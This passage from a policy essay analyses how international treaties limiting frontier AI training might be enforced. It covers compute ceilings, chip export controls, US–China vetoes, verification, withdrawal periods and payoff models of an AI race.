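Wider talks have gone slowly. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue, neither of which can make binding rules. On 21 November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave experts two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons but left open whether it would be binding. A month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules, and that the convention works by consensus.

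Some major powers have also declined to endorse principles that nobody would enforce. Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 states at a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 supporters, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. More than 60 states had endorsed the previous summit's document, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. The declaration carries no penalty, so fear of punishment cannot explain why the United States and China stayed out. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, suggested instead that governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

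### How the proposals would enforce a limit

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. The treaty would therefore be very deep, since it would stop companies from training models at a scale they have already passed. Downs and colleagues would expect it to need heavy penalties.

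Under the draft, anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. States outside the treaty would lose access to such chips. If that failed, the parties would turn to diplomacy and sanctions, and as a last resort could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. That phrase is broad enough to include sabotage or military force.

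A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee the treaty and decide by consensus whether to approve challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites. As the article on the council is worded, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. A Security Council veto usually protects a state when members vote on a penalty, but this veto could protect it before anyone had established the facts. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' intelligence agencies to detect some violations. They argue that the council reflects who matters in AI, and that the treaty can adapt faster if few governments have to agree.

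Either leader could also weaken the treaty without violating it, by refusing to accept a lower ceiling as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that pace, after three years a training run at the ceiling would achieve what once took 27 times as much computation. The director-general of the treaty's technical body could lower the ceiling immediately if there was a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both leaders accepted it. The draft also restricts research to slow this progress, but a new algorithm is easier to hide than a building full of chips, so the ceiling would probably still need lowering.

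Other proposals rely less on the two leaders. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues suggest that an international organisation certify countries for how well they oversee AI. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Like the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties, this depends on a large coalition. The coalition could exclude a small country with little economic harm to its members, but refusing every product made with American or Chinese AI would do most economies too much damage.

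Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional safety treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause projects with unacceptable risks. An institute might then have to stop its own country's leading company. In the United States, the nearest equivalent is part of the Commerce Department, which is also responsible for promoting American business.

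A verifying body could respond in steps, first asking for an explanation, then demanding access and finally suspending benefits. This approach would suit the honest mistakes and ambiguities that Chayes and Chayes emphasise. It would deter a deliberate violator only if suspension hurt and the violator could not block it.

Chips might also enforce the rules automatically. Onni Aarne and James Petrie's 2025 work on hardware-enabled guarantees describes processors that would carry out internationally agreed rules in this way. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions a version in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that each could stop another's development by withholding its key. Having allies on a council would then not be enough to shield a state from enforcement. However, the method would not cover older chips or chips a country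 made for itself in secret. China would also have to trust the design. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the company's H20 chips, which Nvidia denied.

Finke assumes the more pessimistic case, in which signatories cannot switch off one another's chips. Great powers would then face only minor material penalties, and their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. In Guzman's model, this incentive is weakest when everyone already expects a violation. It also depends on detection, because a secret project does not harm a government's reputation until someone finds it.

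| Proposal | Who would act against a violator | What the violator would lose | Weakness against the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A US–China council and its technical body | Chips and trade, and eventually security from attack | Each leader has a veto |
| Trager and colleagues | Certified countries | Exports of goods made with AI, and chip imports | Others depend on trade with them |
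| Scholefield and colleagues | National AI safety institutes | The right to continue a project | The institute answers to its own government |
| Graduated responses | A verifying body | Benefits, in stages | They can refuse access |
| Self-enforcing chips | The hardware or the other key-holders | Use of the chips | They may have other chips |
| Finke | Any state that learns of the violation | Reputation | Others may already expect it |

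### Three groups of states

These designs would reach some states much more easily than others. The table applies the five enforcement steps to a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

| Step | United States and China | States that control chip supply | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Each watches the other but may block inspectors | Factory and export records reveal much | Imports and power use reveal large projects |
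| Complaint | Each is eager to accuse the other | Customers may hesitate | Usually easy, unless a leader is their ally |
| Formal finding | The accused has a veto | An allied leader has a veto | Likely if both leaders agree |
| Penalty decided | The accused has a veto | An allied leader has a veto | Likely if both leaders agree |
| Penalty carried out | Hard, especially against the United States | Possible, but disrupts everyone's supply | Easy while suppliers cooperate |

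Unlike most protected states, each of the two leaders would have a ready accuser, because the other has capable intelligence services and a strong interest in exposing it. But detection would still be uneven. Scher and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, who can speak more freely in the United States than in China. American courts might also enforce a ratified treaty against their own government, while Chinese courts probably would not. American critics could therefore complain of selective enforcement even though the United States had a veto.

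The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan manufactures most of the most advanced processors, and South Korea and Japan supply essential memory, materials and equipment. Together the four governments could deny chips to almost anyone, but they all depend on the United States for their security and would be reluctant to penalise it. Taiwan also raises a legal problem because China claims it as a province and would object to its joining as a state. The WTO solved this by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory, and an AI treaty could copy that approach.

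Chip denial works best against the remaining states, which neither make advanced chips nor have a leader's bargaining power. The United States already uses this leverage outside any treaty. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule that requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre, anywhere, that would rent substantial computing power to companies based in China or other listed countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre changes how it uses them. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion.

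The US Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or put companies on its trade blacklist, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Such pressure can therefore help detect evasion as well as punish it. The rule also shows how a country acting alone tends to favour its own companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that qualifying companies with American headquarters do not need the new licences in those five countries. A treaty that copied this exemption would enforce its rules in a way that favoured one leading country's companies.

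Smuggling makes denial of chips less reliable. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. They opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The investigation was still open in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### Why chip denial works poorly on the leaders

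The threat to deny chips deters a state from breaking an agreement only if compliance would preserve its supply. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, although no AI treaty exists for China to violate. It has also loosened and then tightened its controls within a year. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. It limited shipments of a product to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States. The November rule then tightened access through rented computers. Neither change was a response to a breach of an AI limit, so Chinese officials have little reason to expect that obeying such a limit would end the controls.

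China is also developing substitutes. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few while their country built its own chips. He thought the Chinese chips were probably many years behind. Yet Finke cites an estimate that American models are only about seven months ahead of China's. The gap might be smaller without the controls, but they have not kept China far from the frontier.

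Denying chips to the United States would be harder still. American companies design most of the leading AI processors, and the foreign firms that manufacture them use American technology. China can hurt the United States in other ways, as it showed in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, minerals that many industries need. An effective penalty against the leading AI countries would therefore probably have to target something other than AI. The European Union used a similar approach when it got American steel tariffs lifted by threatening tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit.

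The groups differ even more in their exposure to force. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could lead to nuclear war, so a threat to attack one is hard to believe. A threat against a country without nuclear weapons would be more believable, especially after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites that were under IAEA safeguards. Governments in the third group would know that the treaty's harshest penalty could realistically fall only on states like theirs.

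### Joining a treaty that the leaders can break

Suppose imported AI chips are worth 6 to a middle-sized country, and accepting limits and inspectors reduces that value by 2, so membership is worth 4. If its only alternative is smuggled chips worth 1, it joins.

That calculation might not change if a leader secretly breaks the limits. In the earlier example of ten states, ordinary parties left because powerful states' violations reduced the benefits that only members received. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe benefits members and outsiders alike, so a country that lost this benefit could not regain it by leaving. It would stay for the chips, but it would have less reason to report suspicious shipments or turn away profitable customers for a treaty that had failed in its main purpose.

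Suppose instead that China openly left the treaty and offered other countries chips worth 5 with no limits attached. A member country's outside option would rise from 1 to 5 while membership would still be worth 4, so it would leave. Chip denial therefore depends on continued cooperation between the two states that are hardest to punish under the treaty. If either defected, it would resume its own development and weaken the penalty that kept everyone else inside.

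Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states through influence, offers of security and AI infrastructure, and sanctions if necessary. That is plausible for countries that only want to use AI, but less so for those that hope to build their own frontier systems, because they would give up more by accepting the limits. India stayed out of the NPT for decades and still eventually gained access to nuclear trade. A government that remembered this might hold out for a similar exemption, particularly if both the United States and China wanted good relations with it.

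High membership could hide weak commitment. Many states would comply with a ban on training runs they could not afford anyway, so their compliance would be as weak a test of enforcement as that of the many NPT members that never tried to build a bomb. A better test would be how the few countries able to approach the training limit behaved, and whether any of them began developing chips outside the system.

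### Would fear of the race be enough?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the countries leading in AI have good reasons to restrain themselves. A government might race to build superintelligence because it expects the winner to gain a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, a rival about to lose might attack first. Racing would also leave less time to learn how to control the system, and whoever controlled it could threaten democracy at home. They conclude that the leaders face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to a race as long as it is confident that the other will hold back. In that case, an agreement would depend more on assuring each side that the other is holding back than on punishing violations.

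This example uses invented payoffs to show what the argument requires. Suppose each leader's payoff is 10 for mutual restraint, 20 for winning a race, −40 for losing and −80 for a catastrophe, whichever side causes it. If one side races alone, it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise wins. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 30%, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. The table shows the average payoff for one leader.

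| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the limit | 10 | −48 |
| Breaks the limit | 0 | −31 |

A leader that expects its rival to show restraint does best by doing the same, since this yields 10 rather than 0. If it expects a violation, it does better to race, which yields −31 rather than −48. With these figures, it will keep the limit only if it is at least 63% sure that its rival is doing so. Verification is therefore essential even if both leaders accept the whole argument, and a right to block inspections would undermine the assurance they need.

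The result also depends on how dangerous the leaders think racing is. If they put the chance that a lone racer causes a catastrophe at 5%, breaking the limit while the rival keeps it is worth 15, compared with 10 for restraint. Each leader then gains by violating the limit, whatever the other does, and the treaty would need an expected penalty above 5. Once the chance of catastrophe reaches 10%, a lone violation is no longer worth more than restraint. The danger must also be common knowledge, because a leader that fears a 20% risk may still race if it believes its rival sees only 5%.

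There is little sign of this shared fear yet. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to halt development. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and two months later Bessent said keeping that lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Leaders may exaggerate their confidence in public to improve their bargaining position, and their views could change quickly after a serious accident. But a treaty designed today could not assume the necessary fear exists.

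Katzke and Futerman's argument is also strongest for an all-out race, but a real violation might begin with a training run slightly above the ceiling. That run would add little risk and might bring a useful commercial or military gain. A government could repeat this reasoning many times without ever deciding to race for superintelligence. Fear of catastrophe may prevent an all-out race, but the treaty would still need inspections and penalties for smaller violations, including penalties for the leaders.

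### Slow enforcement and fast computers

Iran's referral to the Security Council came 15 months after the finding of non-compliance. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned build for a one-gigawatt centre would take 12 months. A country outside the treaty could have a new facility running before a comparable diplomatic process produced a referral.

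Finke suggests a four-month notice period for withdrawal, so that a party could respond in time if a state outside the treaty suddenly began to catch up. This is shorter than the notice required by roughly 70% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Such a short period would also help a violator escape enforcement. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before that treaty's enforcement branch could judge its emissions, and a party to an AI treaty could similarly give notice when inspectors began asking questions. A partial remedy is to keep former members liable for what they did before leaving, as the Rome Statute does.

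Construction time understates the problem in the case of the leaders, which already have large numbers of chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At half that speed, the 16 unmonitored chips that Scher and colleagues would allow need about four years to reach their ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. A facility with 100,000 H100s would reach it in less than six hours and could complete a run 100 times larger in 23 days.

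| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 installed H100s | 23 days |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran after the European notice | 30 days |
| Fastest construction of a frontier data centre | About 4 months |
| Estimated American lead over China | About 7 months |
| Iran's case, from finding to referral | 15 months |
| Antigua's gambling case, from complaint to appeal ruling | 25 months |

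Existing American controls were not designed to enforce a ceiling this low. Under the November rule, a data centre can rent the equivalent of about 750 H100s to Chinese companies before its chip suppliers need the new licence. Running at half their peak speed, those chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. The 750-chip threshold may be sensible for slowing a rival's largest projects, but it is almost 50 times the capacity that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

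A prohibited run would not immediately produce superintelligence, because developers also have to prepare data, try out methods and correct failures. Inspectors stationed at a facility should notice quickly if someone locks them out, but the other parties would have little time to decide what to do. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving chips in place allows a fast breakout, and say that dismantling them could lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

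### Possible remedies and who would object

The leaders could start by agreeing to limit each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile defences. Each would accept the other's inspectors at its largest data centres, and neither would have to persuade a council to respond to a violation. If one side broke the limits, the other could stop complying too, but resuming a dangerous race would harm both. They would do better to agree on another penalty, such as tariffs or restrictions on mineral and chip exports.

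Security officials in both countries would dislike having foreign inspectors near their most valuable technology. Americans who want to preserve the country's lead would also object, since Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving it up. China might object if a freeze locked in a seven-month American advantage. Other governments could accept a two-country deal at first because they would lose nothing by it, but they would have reason to resist if the two countries later extended it to everyone and kept control for themselves.

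Agreeing on responses to violations in advance would save time and make favouritism harder. The treaty could suspend chip deliveries to a violator automatically unless members voted to continue them, much as UN sanctions on Iran returned without a vote to impose them. Governments that want to decide each case themselves would object, as would chip makers that stood to lose sales. Suppliers might need compensation, because the cost of a suspension would fall mainly on a few companies in a few countries.

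False alarms are a stronger objection to automatic penalties. If 500 monitored facilities each had a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm in a given year, and one real violation occurred every two years, inspectors would face ten false alarms for every real violation. An automatic trade ban would then usually punish the innocent. The first response should therefore be fast, cheap and easy to reverse, such as a two-week pause at the suspected facility while inspectors investigate. Heavier penalties could follow automatically if the owner refused access or the inspectors confirmed a violation.

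Sharing benefits would give members more to lose by breaking the treaty. The treaty could guarantee chips and AI services to every party in good standing, much as rich countries paid for poorer ones to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. If China had reliable access to better chips, losing that access would be a real penalty. Many members of Congress would oppose such an offer. The Korea Times reports that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that many lawmakers consider the current rules too weak. A country that received more chips could also break out of the treaty faster. Giving countries access to computing power in monitored facilities would be safer than giving them the chips, although they would then depend on whoever ran the facilities.

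Independent findings would address the veto at the earliest steps. A useful model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, with neither the accuser nor the accused voting. If an AI treaty had the same rule, neither leader could block an inspection of itself. The inspectorate would also need a budget that neither leader could cut off, whereas Scher and colleagues propose that the council's members fund it.

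The United States and China would probably both object that inspectors could leak military or commercial secrets. Iran has raised a similar concern about its nuclear sites, and the attacks on those sites make the concern difficult to dismiss. Strict limits on what inspectors may record would help, as would equipment that reports how much training has taken place without revealing the model. A right to demand inspections might also go unused. No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, perhaps because an accuser risks exposing its sources or being wrong in public. Routine inspections of every large facility, including American and Chinese ones, would not require an accusation.
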